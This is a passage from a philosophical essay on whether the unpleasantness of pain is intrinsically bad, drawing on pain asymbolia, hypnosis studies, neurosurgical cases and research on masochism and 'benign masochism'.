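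*The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure* (Bramble 2013) defends the view that an unpleasant experience is just one that contains a distinctive kind of feeling. Bramble answers the heterogeneity problem and what he calls Findlay's objection, which is that if unpleasantness is one more feeling, like the taste of mint, it is puzzling that everyone should be averse to it. Attitude theorists avoid this puzzle because they hold that aversion is what makes an experience unpleasant. A realist can say that people are averse to the feeling because they can tell that it is bad, but this already assumes that it is bad.

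The heterogeneity problem therefore does not refute the felt-quality claim. Attitude theorists can fairly ask for more evidence of a common feeling than anyone has found, but they also need a common attitude. The runner's wish to be rid of her ache and a widower's wish to be rid of his grief do not obviously have more in common than the ache and the grief do. The widower may not even want his grief to stop, since he may think he owes it to his wife, but the grief is still unpleasant. Heathwood would have to show that the widower is averse to the feeling itself while also wishing to keep it.

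### Does pain report that something is bad?

In *What makes pains unpleasant?*, Bain (2013) agrees with attitude theorists that sensory quality alone does not make pain unpleasant, but he explains unpleasantness by what pain represents. On his view, called evaluativism, a runner's ache represents her thighs as, roughly, damaged, and if the ache is unpleasant, it also represents the damage as bad. One rival theory explains unpleasantness by people's inclination to stop their pains. According to another, pain is a kind of command, such as "Keep your weight off that leg!" Bain objects that neither theory accounts for the reasons that unpleasant pain gives people. A shouted order, for example, can make someone jump without giving her any reason to obey it.

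Evaluativism fits a sprained ankle better than it fits a runner's sore thighs. Muscles that ache after training usually recover and grow stronger, so the state that the ache represents as bad may not be bad for the runner. An evaluativist can reply that the ache is then a kind of illusion, like a straight stick that looks bent in water. But learning this would not make the ache less unpleasant, and the runner wants the unpleasantness to stop.

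The most serious objection is that representing something as bad need not itself be bad. A doctor can write to tell the runner that her knee is in a bad way, and nothing is bad about the letter. If her pain were only a similar report, taking a painkiller would be like tearing up the letter. Mitchell strengthens the objection with the example of a torturer who promises to stop after two minutes, repair the tooth he has damaged and erase his victim's memory. The victim is tough enough to feel no fear. His pain therefore signals no lasting damage and has no bad effects, but many people will still think that those two minutes are bad for him simply because of what he undergoes.

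An evaluativist might add that people have a separate desire not to be in unpleasant states. But then the desire seems to make the torture bad, and the evaluativist has become an attitude theorist about badness. She might instead say that perceiving something bad in one's own body is worse than reading about it. This is true, but the obvious difference is that perceiving it hurts. If it is worse because it hurts, then pain is bad because of how it feels.

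Evaluativism also gives the disclosure claim less support than it might appear to. On this theory, a pain presents a person with something bad, but the bad thing is the state of her thigh or tooth. Pearce and Rawlette need the experience to reveal its *own* badness.

### Aches that people don't mind

*The badness of pain* (Bradford, 2020) compares three ways of dealing with pains that people do not mind or even enjoy. Bradford uses "dolorism" for the straightforward view that pain is bad because it feels unpleasant. Dolorism explains the badness of pain in the most natural way, but it implies that a runner's ache is bad for her even if she relishes it. Conditionalists avoid this by making the badness of unpleasantness depend on the person's attitude, so that the ache is bad only if she minds it. Bradford thinks this loses dolorism's appeal, because the feeling no longer explains the badness.

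On Bradford's own view, reverse conditionalism, an unpleasant feeling is bad because of how it feels, unless the person has an attitude that defeats its badness, such as welcoming the feeling or being unbothered by it. Conditionalists and reverse conditionalists will agree about a runner who hates her ache and about one who relishes it, but they can disagree about someone who has no attitude to her own experience. A newborn with colic, for example, may have no attitude, even a primitive one, to how he feels. A conditionalist who requires such an attitude would then have to deny that his pain is bad for him, whereas Bradford can say that it is bad because nothing has defeated its badness.

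In *Passé Pains*, Bramble quotes several of Bradford's examples. Bradford's hands ache as she types, and she notices the unpleasantness but isn't bothered by it. Other people enjoy deep massage, freezing lakes or pressing on a loose tooth. Bradford insists that they enjoy the unpleasantness itself, and that someone who loves chillies is disappointed by ones that don't burn. Some cases of masochism may be similar.

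If she is right about these cases, Rawlette is wrong to identify badness with a felt quality, because the typist's ache still feels unpleasant but is no longer bad. The disclosure claim would also need qualifying, because to know that her ache was bad, a person would have to know her attitude to it as well as how it felt. But this would not refute realism, since whether she welcomes the ache is not a matter of judgment.

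Rawlette could insist that the typist's ache is still slightly bad. Bradford denies this, and says that losing the ache would make the typist better off only by letting her type faster. But it is hard to tell whether pain this mild is slightly bad or not bad at all. The chilli-lover is a better example for Bradford, because the burning can be intense. But Rawlette can say that a strong pleasure outweighs the burn, and we may not be able to tell by introspection whether the pleasure outweighs the burn's badness or removes it.

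Bramble accepts the examples but rejects the explanation. He argues that if a pain is bad for someone until she stops minding it, her not minding looks like a mistake, and it is odd that a mistake should cancel the badness. Bradford could borrow Parfit's answer that nobody needs a reason to like cold showers, and people who come to like them have made no mistake. Bramble also asks why the attitude has to occur at the same time as the pain, since ceasing to mind last year's toothache can't make it true that the toothache was never bad. Bradford has a reasonable reply to this too, because she thinks the attitude alters the pain's value in the way that one part of a whole can alter the value of another, and this year's calm is not part of last year's experience.

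Grief and loneliness are harder cases for her. Bramble points out that a person's indifference to such feelings can be a sign that they are too bad to cope with. A prisoner who has spent ten years in solitary confinement may no longer mind being lonely. But if he still feels lonely, it seems wrong to say that the loneliness has stopped being bad for him. Anyone who wants to end suffering should be wary of a theory on which wearing people down until they no longer object would end it.

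Bramble thinks that pains stop being bad when they become "purely repeated", that is, when they add no new kind of unpleasantness to a person's life. The runner's first bout of sore thighs was bad for her, but the fiftieth adds nothing she hasn't felt before. Her indifference is then a sensible response to a pain that no longer harms her, not what makes it harmless. Strictly, he thinks the badness lies in her life as a whole having contained some pain of that kind, and that neither the first ache nor the fiftieth has its own amount of badness.

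Bramble's view explains why experienced athletes and travellers shrug off discomforts that upset beginners, but it also implies that a woman's hundredth migraine does her no further intrinsic harm if it feels exactly like her earlier ones. Bramble agrees that her despair at having yet another migraine, and the pleasures it makes her miss, can harm her, but he warns readers not to count these when judging whether the migraine itself does. Even without them, the hundredth migraine hurts as much as the first and she minds it as much, so it is hard to believe that a doctor who relieves it helps her only by preventing its other effects.

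Yoonhee Jung's 2025 revision of Bradford's account contains a perfectionist clause. Perfectionists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it develops and exercises human capacities. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher (2022) argues that no perfectionist theory so far, including a sophisticated one of Bradford's own, explains why all the pains that are bad for people are bad. A stubbed toe seems bad even if it interferes with no significant capacity. But reverse conditionalism could use a perfectionist clause only to restrict which attitudes can defeat pain's badness, while the feeling would still explain why pain is bad. The runner's welcoming of her ache might then defeat its badness, because it belongs to an activity that develops her strength and endurance. The prisoner's indifference to his loneliness would not make it any less bad for him, because that indifference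 comes from the decay of his capacity for company.

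## What do pain asymbolia and other dissociations show?

People with pain asymbolia seem to mind none of their pains, wherever on the body they feel them. A runner who no longer minds her sore thighs, by contrast, still minds other pains. Pain asymbolia is the most striking of several cases in which the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness seem not to occur together.

### Patients who laugh at pinpricks

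Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient, a woman who also had trouble understanding speech, hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or hit her with hard objects. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their remark that she never pulled her arm back with any strength and never tried to avoid the investigator. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, translate a scene in which she laughed, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held her hand out further towards the examiner. Another time she said a prick hurt but she didn't know what it really was, and wondered whether the pain was in her heart.

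Later patients behaved in similar ways. One told Otto Pötzl and Stengel in 1937 that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me; that is nothing". Another recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not respond, and the lorry almost ran him over. The condition is very rare. Schilder recorded eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, a German history of the diagnosis. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 in the whole literature.

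*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) is the most careful study. It included only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. Of the six who qualified, four had damage in the left half of the brain and two in the right, and all had damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. The researchers pricked and pinched them, applied painful heat, squeezed their calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with punches and with needles to the eyes. No patient pulled away from the painful stimuli or winced, and some laughed. None became angry, and five of the six also ignored spoken threats. Painful stimuli still raised their heart rates and made them sweat, as in other people.

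Berthier and colleagues also asked three of the patients to say when a stimulus became painful and when it became intolerable. The patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, but the difference may mean little with so few people. The range between painful and intolerable was more than 600 per cent greater in the patients. They seemed to know roughly when a stimulus started to hurt, but hardly cared how much stronger it became.

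Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients feel pain at all. Many of them had language problems, and the examiners sometimes asked leading questions such as "Did that hurt?" Some patients also denied feeling pain, including two in a 1948 study who said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some asymbolics had no language problems and did call their experience pain. People who remember what pain used to be like might well be unsure what to call it once it has changed. Those who never call anything painful may have been misdiagnosed.

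Duval and Klein are probably right that one rigorous case would be enough to show that pain can occur without distress. But the old reports are less rigorous than one would like, and Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* that nobody has replicated the finding that insular damage causes asymbolia.

### Drugs, surgery and hypnosis

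Before philosophers took up asymbolia, their usual example of pain without distress was patients on morphine. In emergency rooms, these patients often say that they still feel the pain but it no longer matters to them. However, Duval and Klein note that the effect soon passes, is hard to study ethically, and is reported by people who are "very, very high on morphine".

Surgeons once treated chronic pain with prefrontal lobotomies, which damage the front of the brain. Afterwards, patients often said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, observes that these patients still winced and pulled away when they felt new pains, which asymbolics typically don't do. He suggests that the operation relieved their anxiety about the chronic pain without making the pain itself less unpleasant. Someone who stops lying awake worrying about what a backache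 means suffers much less, even if the backache feels as unpleasant as before.

In a cingulotomy, surgeons destroy part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Early surgeons reported that patients still had the sensation of pain but were less distressed by it. Feinstein and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about these reports. Most of the early studies had poor controls, and none measured how patients responded to a standard painful stimulus. In a later study, most patients reported mild improvement after a year and brooded less about their pain, but most still had a lot of it. Only two studies tested a patient with painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patient rated the stimuli as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

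Hypnosis provides better evidence, because experimenters can raise and lower the unpleasantness of the same stimulus in the same person. Pierre Rainville and his colleagues did this in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997). Eight hypnotised volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water for a minute while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. In one condition, the experimenters told them that they would still feel burning and pricking but that comfort and well-being would spread through the hand. In another, they suggested the opposite. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed, while their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Activity rose and fell with the unpleasantness in the anterior cingulate but did not change in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes bodily sensation.

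The steady intensity is less impressive because, as Rainville explains in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*, the team chose these eight people from earlier experiments for being highly hypnotisable and having shown large changes in unpleasantness with small changes in intensity. The scans therefore show what happens in the brains of people who can separate the two, but not how common that ability is. The earlier experiments used groups of 20 to 24 people with a wide range of hypnotisability, and *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation* reports that unpleasantness also changed largely independently of intensity in those groups.

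The separation worked in only one direction. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation and Pain Affect* (Rainville, 1998) reports that when the experimenters suggested the sensation would be stronger or weaker, unpleasantness changed along with it. This makes sense if unpleasantness is usually a response to the sensation. Hypnosis can change the response without changing the sensation, but a weaker sensation normally provokes a weaker response.

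The volunteers may have said only what the hypnotist wanted to hear. The change in brain activity makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The experiments also altered how unpleasant a pain was, which is different from producing a pain that isn't unpleasant at all. The main evidence for such pains still comes from asymbolia and morphine.

### Distress without a located pain

If pain can occur without unpleasantness, perhaps its unpleasantness can also occur without its sensory qualities. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes a 57-year-old man with a stroke in the part of the right hemisphere that processes touch and other bodily sensations. When the researchers applied strong enough brief pulses of laser heat to his left hand, he reported something clearly unpleasant somewhere between his fingertips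 and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. But he could not say what kind of sensation it was, and would not call it hot, burning or painful.

This case looks like the reverse of asymbolia, and it is about the closest medical example of a feeling of badness on its own. But Duval and Klein report that many people find it unconvincing, because the man may just have felt a pain that he couldn't locate. He did place it somewhere in his arm. The case also can't show whether the bad part was a feeling or his dislike of whatever he felt, since he had both.

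Some scientists think pain is distressing because of activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. Feinstein and colleagues studied a man they call Roger, who had a viral infection at 28 that destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain. If this common view were right, the damage should have made him indifferent to pain.

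At 55, he put a hand in ice-cold water on four separate days, with a curtain hiding the water so that he couldn't tell in advance whether it would be cold or warm. His pain rating in the cold water reached the top of a ten-point scale on three days and 8.7 on the other. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. On the third day he shouted, "I want it out!" In warm water he reported no pain and kept his hand in for the full three minutes. He also understood the difference between pain and being bothered by it. He gave the example of the blood test he had to do for his diabetes, which hurt but didn't bother him much because he had to do it.

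Roger's case shows that people can suffer without most of the regions that scientists had associated with suffering. He may even have suffered more than usual, perhaps because those regions normally help control pain. His case does not show that asymbolia is unreal. He had lived with his injury for 27 years, so other parts of his brain may have taken over, whereas Berthier's patients had recent strokes. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review from October 2025, still lists insular damage as a cause of asymbolia, but also describes newer work that traces pain syndromes to shared networks instead of isolated sites. If unpleasantness depends on a network, Roger may have kept enough of it to suffer. Nobody has yet found a place in the brain that a realist could identify as the location of the badness.

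### What are asymbolics missing?

In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007), Nikola Grahek argued that people with pain asymbolia have pain without painfulness. He thought ordinary pain combines a sensation, which tells a person where and how strongly something hurts, with an emotional component that makes it unpleasant and moves her to act. In asymbolia, brain damage prevents the two from joining, which leaves the patient with a sensation that Grahek called blunt and inert.

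If this is right, the cases refute the claim that all pain feels bad. Refusing to call an asymbolic's experience "pain" would save the claim, but only by changing the label. Hedonic value realists don't need the claim, because they hold that *unpleasantness* is bad. On Grahek's account, the asymbolic doesn't find a pinprick unpleasant, so realists can say that nothing intrinsically bad happens to him, although he might bleed or get an infection. Rawlette's two-component account of pain fits this view well.

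Pain asymbolia fits attitude theories as well as it fits hedonic value realism. The patients stopped reporting unpleasantness and stopped showing any sign of dislike, so their cases can't show whether the unpleasantness or the dislike made their earlier pains bad. The cases do support a narrower conclusion that both sides accept, that the sensation alone did not make those pains bad.

Grahek's account does not easily explain why the man failed to get out of the lorry's way. If his only problem was that his pains were no longer unpleasant, he should still have moved, because people have other reasons to avoid being run over. As Bain points out, people who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury. Asymbolics seem to be even worse than these people at learning what to avoid.

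In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein therefore argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which is why they ignore lorries and threats as well as pinpricks. Klein also accepts the theory that a pain is a command to protect part of the body. On this account, an asymbolic receives the command but is like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise that the policeman is talking to him. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, add that asymbolia, understood this way, looks much like depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. If that is right, milder versions of asymbolia may be fairly common.

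Klein's reading could be harder for realists to accommodate. As Bain understands it, the asymbolic's pain is just as unpleasant as anyone else's and fails to move him only because he doesn't care about his body. A realist who thinks that unpleasantness is always bad would then have to say that something bad is happening to a man who cheerfully offers his other hand for more pain. The disclosure claim would face a greater problem, because this man would have the bad feeling and understand the word "bad", yet find nothing wrong. Pearce could reply that the brain damage has also destroyed the man's ability to recognise the badness, but then having the feeling would not be enough to reveal its badness, and the sufferer would also have to care about his body.

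However, there are good reasons to doubt that asymbolics' pains are unpleasant. Bain asks why, if they are, the patients deny it and don't even grimace. He also asks why indifference to one's body should make an unpleasant feeling easier to ignore. A man who doesn't care whether he keeps his teeth will still want his toothache to stop. Klein may not need to claim that asymbolics' pains are unpleasant. As Griffith and Kind describe his view, pain is only the body's command, while suffering is a further negative reaction to that command. An asymbolic could then have the pain without the suffering, and realists would have nothing to explain.

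Bain agrees with Klein that asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies, and with Grahek that their pains are not unpleasant, and he thinks the first explains the second. On his evaluativist theory, a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as bad. He thinks damage can strike a person as bad in this way only if she cares about her body. In his analogy, two people see that a falling rock is about to break a vase, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid.

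This has the advantage of explaining why the patients were indifferent to lorries as well as pins. But Schilder and Stengel's patient still drank when she was thirsty. If thirst is unpleasant in the same way as pain, it should have stopped bothering her too. Bain suggests, among other replies, that she may have stopped caring about damage to her body but still cared about its needs. That is possible, but nothing else in the reports supports it, and Bain himself draws his conclusions on the assumption that a condition like the one reported exists.

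On Bain's account, whether a pain is bad for someone depends indirectly on whether she cares about her body. Realists can accept this. Caring would be part of what it takes to have an unpleasant pain, and the pain could still be bad because of how it feels. Caring about one's body also requires no judgment about value, so the badness could still be independent of judgment. Bain does not claim that it is, and says his theory is compatible with positions ranging from realism about badness to the view that badness does not exist.

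### Is unpleasantness still bad?

Only an experience that was plainly unpleasant but not bad in itself would refute the value claim. Asymbolia would be such a case only if the patients' pains were still unpleasant, and most of the evidence suggests that they weren't. So we can use the dissociations to identify which part of pain to evaluate, but not to determine that part's value.

Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, sets asymbolic pains aside for this reason and asks only about unpleasant ones. Manolo Martínez, one of his opponents, thinks pain is bad because it interferes with a person's plans. This would also explain why an asymbolic's pain seems harmless, since it doesn't interrupt anything. Bain answers with a story about Stan, an old man calmly awaiting a painless death within minutes, who wants to watch the sun go down first. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, feels a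 brief, intense pain and misses the last moment of the sunset. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him for just as long. The stone does no damage, and neither event upsets him. Bain thinks the version with the stone is slightly worse for Stan, and that only the pain's unpleasantness can explain why.

The example persuasively supports the view that unpleasantness is bad for its subject apart from its effects, but it doesn't show that this badness is judgment-independent. An antirealist would also prefer that Stan miss the stone, and can say that she is expressing her own attitude or reporting his.

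### Can someone suffer without wanting to escape?

Unpleasantness might also be separable from the urge to get away, much as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" a reward from "wanting" it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so experimenters can look for signs of enjoyment separately from the effort a rat makes to get food. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Other experiments have made rats eat much more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more. Berridge thinks something similar happens in addiction, when people crave a drug they no longer much enjoy.

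People can have an urge to avoid something that isn't unpleasant. Bain's example is the urge not to step on the cracks in the pavement. An urge to escape is therefore not enough to make an experience unpleasant.

The evidence is much weaker for the other half, a person who suffers without any urge to escape. Bain reports that Corns, who argues that unpleasantness and motivation can each occur without the other, concedes that the examples of unpleasantness without motivation are inconclusive. Roger is not an example. When Feinstein and colleagues tried to scan his brain while he was in pain, he couldn't keep still enough for them to use the results.

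Asymbolia differs from the case of the rats without dopamine, which stopped seeking food but kept the facial reactions that suggest enjoyment. If asymbolics had lost only the urge to withdraw and kept the unpleasantness, we might expect them to grimace without pulling their hands away. Berthier's patients neither grimaced nor pulled their hands away. This suggests that they had lost the unpleasantness as well as the urge, which counts in favour of Grahek and Bain.

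Another possible example is akinetic mutism, in which people are awake but hardly move or speak. Feinstein and colleagues note that these patients often seem completely indifferent to pain, and that most have large injuries to the anterior cingulate and a neighbouring area involved in movement. Some of them may suffer but feel no impulse to do anything about it, or it is just as possible that they feel no distress. Observers have very little evidence either way, because the patients hardly speak or move.

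Even a clear case of "liking" or disliking without "wanting" might prove less than it seemed to. Berridge uses "wanting" for a pull towards rewards and the things associated with them, as distinct from a considered wish. A rat that no longer looks for sugar may still like the taste of it. Similarly, a patient might feel no impulse to move his hand out of cold water and still hate how it feels. His case would be a counterexample to the view that unpleasantness is an impulse to escape, but not to the view that it consists in disliking a sensation. Berridge also allows that "liking" reactions can occur without conscious pleasure, so a lasting grimace would be only indirect evidence of the felt quality that realists have in mind.

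The case that would trouble defenders of the motivation claim is a more extreme one, in which someone suffers, knows exactly how bad it feels, and has no wish at all for it to stop. If someone fully acquainted with his own agony were indifferent to it, there would be little reason to expect that understanding other people's agony must make anyone care. No reported patient clearly fits this description.

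## Does masochism show that pain is not always bad?

Some people pay to be whipped, and many more order the hottest curry on the menu. They seem to want the pain itself, which is harder for realists to explain than a patient who merely doesn't mind a pinprick. The objection runs as follows:

1. Some people seek pain for its own sake and enjoy it.
2. If pain revealed its own badness to whoever felt it, nobody would do this.
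3. So pain does not reveal its own badness.

The appeal to masochism is an objection to the disclosure claim. A stronger version adds that pain is not bad when someone enjoys it, which would also threaten the value claim. Both versions work only if "pain" means unpleasant experience, because realism is compatible with someone enjoying a sting that they don't find unpleasant.

Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. A gossip can know that gossip is unkind and still enjoy it, and a masochist might recognise that the hurting is bad but find the whole experience worth having. Recognising the badness would rule out seeking the pain only if it always gave people a motive to avoid pain and that motive always outweighed their other motives. The first condition is close to the motivation claim, but the second is much stronger. Masochism is therefore the biggest problem for someone who, like Pearce,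 thinks that suffering both reveals its badness and motivates whoever understands it.

### Why people seek pain

Much of the pain that people seek is a means to something else. A marathon runner may put up with sore legs to finish. People who injure themselves are often trying to escape a worse feeling. *Acute, Chronic, and Everyday Physical Pain in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that emotional relief may come from the pain itself or from its ending. According to Malejko, Neff and colleagues (2018), in *Somatosensory Stimulus Intensity Encoding in Borderline Personality Disorder*, patients with borderline personality disorder typically report reduced pain, or none, while injuring themselves. *Advancing a temporal framework for understanding the biology of nonsuicidal self-injury* cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies, which found that people who self-injure have higher pain thresholds,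 tolerate more pain and rate it as less intense. Those measures don't settle how unpleasant the pain is. But if people hurt themselves to end their distress, their behavior is little evidence that suffering seems fine to the people experiencing it.

Relief can also make pain worth having. Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, describe an experiment in which people who held a hand in ice water for 90 seconds enjoyed a chocolate biscuit afterwards more than people whose water was at room temperature. The pleasure came after the pain, so nobody had to enjoy the pain itself.

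Some sexual masochism may work in a similar way. Vetterlein and colleagues surveyed people with and without a sadomasochistic preference, matching the two groups for age and sex. Chronic pain affected 47.2 per cent of those with the preference and 29.4 per cent of those without it. The researchers suggest that some people with chronic pain may use sadomasochism to cope with it, although the survey can't show whether the pain or the preference came first.

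Grief is a different case because people can value it without enjoying it. A widower may refuse a pill that would remove his grief because he thinks grieving is fitting or keeps him close to his wife. A realist can accept either as a reason to endure something intrinsically bad.

In *Pain and Value*, Swenson (2006) offers another way to account for pain that people value. He argues that a pain includes both a sensation and the person's reaction to it, and that fear, desire and the pain's perceived meaning all affect how bad it is. The same throbbing in the head is worse for a cancer patient who takes it as a reminder of death. He thinks a pain can even be intrinsically good in some contexts. He also holds that many pains are bad because they take away people's control over their thoughts and bodies. If so, it should matter that a masochist, unlike a torture victim, has usually chosen his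 pain and can stop it.

Chillies and very hot baths are harder to explain as means to an end, because people seem to want the burn. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues call this "benign masochism". On their account, the body mistakes something harmless for a threat, and the person enjoys knowing that she is safe. In a study published in 2013, they asked 243 students and 147 people recruited online to rate how much they liked 29 initially unpleasant things, on a scale from 0 to 100. Spicy food averaged 55, and 64 per cent rated it above 50. Flashes of cold pain, like the first seconds of a cold shower, averaged only 17.

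Rozin's team also noted that nobody seems to like nausea, and Pearce similarly says that no class of people relishes being waterboarded. The taste for unpleasant things therefore seems to have limits, but a defender of the disclosure claim still has to explain the cases where people do like them.

### Is the pain still unpleasant?

The simplest realist reply is that masochists have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. They would then resemble people with pain asymbolia, but only for particular pains in particular settings.

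*The importance of context* (Leknes, Berna and colleagues, 2013) found that people rated the same heat as painful or pleasant, on average, depending on the alternative. Sixteen healthy volunteers had heat applied to their forearms for four seconds at a time. In one session, they received either moderately painful heat or harmless warmth. In the other, they received either the same moderate heat or something much hotter, and an arrow showed when they had escaped the worse option. They rated each sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). The moderate heat averaged −1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when it was intense pain.

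The volunteers' ratings of the pain's intensity also fell, from 5.3 to 3.4, and their sweat glands responded less, so they hadn't simply come to like an unchanged pain. The scale had another limitation, which the researchers point out. It ran from pain to pleasure, so it could record only the balance of a mixed feeling. A volunteer who marked +1 may have felt nothing unpleasant, or he may have felt some unpleasantness outweighed by relief.

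In *Contextual modulation of pain in masochists*, Kamping, Andoh and colleagues gave painful laser pulses to 16 masochists and 16 other people while showing them various pictures, and asked them to rate the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only when the pictures showed masochistic scenes. With those pictures, the masochists rated the pain's unpleasantness at 1.59 out of 10, compared with 3.24 for the others, and its intensity at 2.18 compared with 3.52.

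This gives the realist's reply some support, but less than the gap between the groups suggests. Without any picture, the masochists rated the unpleasantness at 2.23 and the others rated it at 2.69. The masochistic pictures lowered the masochists' ratings by 0.64 and raised the others' by 0.55, so nearly half of the increase in the gap came from people who found the pictures nasty. The masochists' pain also remained somewhat unpleasant on average. The experiment did not really separate intensity from unpleasantness, because people who rated a pain as more intense nearly always rated it as more unpleasant. It also did not measure whether anyone enjoyed the pulses.

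Two other small studies did measure pleasure. In *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010) gave laser pulses to people with masochistic habits, without showing them erotic pictures. These participants rated the pain as pleasant, averaging 4.5 on a scale from −10 to +10, while a comparison group averaged −1.5. The groups did not differ significantly in how intense they found the pain. Like the scale that Leknes's volunteers used, this one could not show whether pleasure had replaced the unpleasantness or outweighed it.

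The other study is a bigger problem for the realist's reply. *Attitudes and emotions towards pain and sensitivity to painful stimuli* (2015) compared 17 people who regularly engaged in masochism with 17 who did not. The masochists described everyday pain as just as intense and unpleasant as the others did, but they also got pleasure from it. During sadomasochistic sessions, more intense pain went with more pleasure. Vetterlein and colleagues call the finding about everyday pain ambiguous, and it rests on a few people's questionnaire answers. Taken at face value, though, it means a pain can be fully unpleasant and enjoyable at once.

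### Pleasure at the edge of the bearable

Klein (2014), in *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, argues that people sometimes enjoy pain itself. He admits that many supposed cases have simpler explanations. When the Roman hero Mucius Scaevola thrust his hand into a fire to intimidate the Etruscans, he did it for glory and did not enjoy the burning. Pain can also release endorphins, the body's own opioids, which cause a mild euphoria distinct from the pain. But these explanations imply that people would be content with the glory or the euphoria without the pain, whereas a child who keeps wiggling a loose tooth seems to want the ache, and some people pay more to be whipped than they would for sex.

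Masochism involves more than being glad to be in pain. Klein imagines waking from an operation in which he might have lost a leg. He would be pleased that the leg hurt, because this would mean he still had it, but he would not enjoy how the pain felt.

Klein thinks the pleasure comes from pain that is almost too much to bear, which he calls "penumbral" pain. A child pushes a loose tooth until it nearly hurts too much, backs off and tries again. Chilli-lovers want a burn they can only just stand, and sexual masochists talk about finding their edge. Being at the edge is not always pleasant. For example, a visitor to a grim historical museum may find it almost unbearable and not enjoy it. When being at the edge is pleasant, it may be because the experience is new, takes self-control, expresses trust in a partner, or makes the person feel she is growing stronger.

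On this account, the child has a bodily sensation in his gum, the sensation hurts, and he finds the hurting pleasant. Klein calls the hurting "painfulness" and thinks it is a felt quality that burns share with grief, extreme hunger and painfully loud noises. This quality is close to what realists mean by unpleasantness, so his theory supports the felt-quality claim.

Klein's account conflicts with the reply that masochists don't find their pain unpleasant. On his account, a child enjoys the pain of a loose tooth because it is close to the limit of what he can bear. If the tooth didn't hurt, he would have nothing to enjoy. Klein's masochist enjoys being bothered by the pain, unlike Street's patient, who enjoys a sensation that has stopped bothering him.

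Only some of Rozin's findings support Klein's theory. His team asked some of the online participants whether their favourite version of an experience was the most extreme they could tolerate. Of those who answered about roller coasters, 59 per cent agreed, but only 24 per cent agreed about painful massage, one of Klein's examples. In an earlier experiment with chilli-flavoured crackers, many people preferred a burn just below the level they found unpleasant or refused to taste. If their favourite burn was not yet unpleasant, they were close to finding it unpleasant rather than unbearable, and the realist's simple reply would be right about them. Klein needs cases in which the person is already well past the point of unpleasantness.

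Suppose the masochist does have some unpleasant feeling. The realist can then give Rawlette's answer, that a good feeling accompanies the bad one and sometimes outweighs it. Klein's theory adds that the good feeling is *about* the bad one, so nobody could have this pleasure without the bad feeling. That dependence is peculiar, but it doesn't stop the bad feeling from being bad. Klein quotes Aristotle, who thought that anger was painful but also pleasant to dwell on, because the angry man looks forward to revenge.

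This reply also fits Klein's observation that masochistic pleasures repel people while attracting them. The child keeps letting go of the tooth. If the ache didn't repel him at all, it would be hard to maintain that it was revealing its badness to him. But the repulsion doesn't show that the ache *is* revealing its badness, since an antirealist can attribute the repulsion to dislike. Bradford would say that the child's enjoyment defeats the badness instead of outweighing it, which Klein's theory leaves open.

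### Would an opioid blocker end the enjoyment?

In a 2013 online discussion, Pearce gave a chemical version of the reply that pleasure outweighs the pain. He said that painful treatment in certain ritual settings releases the body's own opioids, which are intensely rewarding. He predicted that masochists who took an opioid blocker would no longer find masochism fun. He concluded that masochism confirms the importance of pleasure and pain instead of undermining it.

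Nobody appears to have published a test of this prediction. Researchers would need to give masochists an opioid blocker such as naloxone or naltrexone on one occasion and a placebo on another, then compare how much they enjoyed the pain. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* reports that few studies have examined the biology of BDSM.

The closest clinical evidence concerns conditions other than masochism. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* on compulsive sexual behaviour list five case reports, three open studies and one randomised trial of naltrexone. The drug may work partly by making sex less pleasurable, but these patients' problem was compulsion, not enjoyment of pain. *Opioid Antagonists May Reverse Endogenous Opiate "Dependence"* discusses opioid blockers as a treatment for self-injury. Many of the people it describes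 show no sign of pain when they hurt themselves. One proposed explanation is that their own opioids dull the pain, which would mean that they feel less of it rather than that they enjoy it.

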